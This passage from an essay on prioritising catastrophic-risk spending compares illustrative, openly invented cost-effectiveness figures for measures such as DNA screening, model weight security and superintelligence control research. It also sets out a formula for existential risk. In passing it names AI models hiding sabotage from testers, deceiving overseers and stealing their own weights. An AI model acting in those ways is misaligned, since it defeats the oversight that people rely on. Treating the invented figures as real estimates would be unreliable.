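The DNA screening row shows how the figures work. The biosecurity experts' baseline forecast implies about a 3% chance in ten years of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Suppose such an epidemic kills 5 million people on average and $1 billion spent on screening prevents a tenth of the risk. The spending then saves 0.3% × 5 million = 15,000 lives in expectation. If one in 3,000 such epidemics would instead end in extinction, the spending also lowers extinction risk by one in a million, which is equivalent to saving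 another 8,300 lives in expectation. The other rows also rest on invented assumptions, so the table illustrates a method and does not estimate real cost-effectiveness.

| Measure, $1 billion each | Lives saved in smaller disasters | Cut in extinction risk, per million | Total lives saved | Rank by lives | Rank by extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air and protective equipment | 20,000 | 0.8 | 26,600 | 1 | 5 |
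| Outside tests and incident reports | 8,000 | 2.0 | 24,600 | 2 | 2 |
| DNA screening | 15,000 | 1.0 | 23,300 | 3 | 4 |
| Security for model weights | 7,000 | 1.8 | 21,900 | 4 | 3 |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | 0 | 2.5 | 20,800 | 5 | 1 |
| Misuse safeguards on models | 10,000 | 0.7 | 15,800 | 6 | 6 |
| Nuclear safeguards and hotlines | 9,000 | 0.5 | 13,200 | 7 | 7 |
| Patching hospitals and power grids | 5,000 | 0.2 | 6,700 | 8 | 8 |

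Both budgets fund outside testing, DNA screening and security for model weights. They differ only in the fourth item, which is cleaner air and better masks in the first budget and research on controlling superintelligence in the second.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, so any reduction in extinction risk also counts as lives saved. If these measures did only a tenth as much against extinction as estimated, the extinction ranking would stay the same, because every figure in that column would shrink equally. But in the ranking by lives, research on superintelligence would fall from fifth place to last and misuse safeguards would replace weight security in the top four. Only screening and outside testing would then be in both budgets.

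The budgets also differ if any measure can use a second billion. Suppose that billion achieves half as much as the first. For the extinction budget, the second billion for research on superintelligence, at 1.25 per million, would then be worth more than the first billion for DNA screening. Screening would drop out of that budget but stay in the other, so two funders could agree that screening is excellent and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

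Expert opinion offers some evidence that practical measures help, but little guidance on which should come first. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume that governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts against AI risks, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 fell from 21% to 12%. But the experts still gave each of the survey's 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so they did not expect such efforts to be enough.

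### Where the agreement ends

People who agree on a measure may still want different versions of it. For DNA screening, a law that covers every supplier is the most urgent improvement if the goal is to stop a novice from ordering a known virus. Someone who fears that a superintelligent AI will design a new pathogen would rather fund software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does. An outside tester with only a month has to choose between measuring how much a model helps with biology and checking it for hidden sabotage. Security that stops a criminal gang from stealing a model's weights may not stop a foreign government or the model itself.

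A formula from Sienicki and Sienicki helps to locate a deeper disagreement. They divide existential risk into a part that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that does not:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 95%. The existential risk through the catastrophe is then 0.5%. If the existential risk by other routes, including gradual disempowerment, is 1%, the total is 1.5%. Measures that halve the chance of catastrophe lower the total to 1.25%, a reduction of a sixth. If the risk by other routes is 0.1%, the same measures reduce the total by about 42%.

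Screening, masks and hotlines mostly affect the first part. Outside tests can affect both if the testers look for deception and for failures of human oversight. People who expect humanity to lose control gradually, without a noticeable disaster, should therefore be much less satisfied with Narayan's defences than people who expect an engineered plague. Some work serves only one target, such as stockpiling nerve-agent antidotes for a chemical attack, or stocking remote refuges so survivors can rebuild civilisation after nearly everyone has died.
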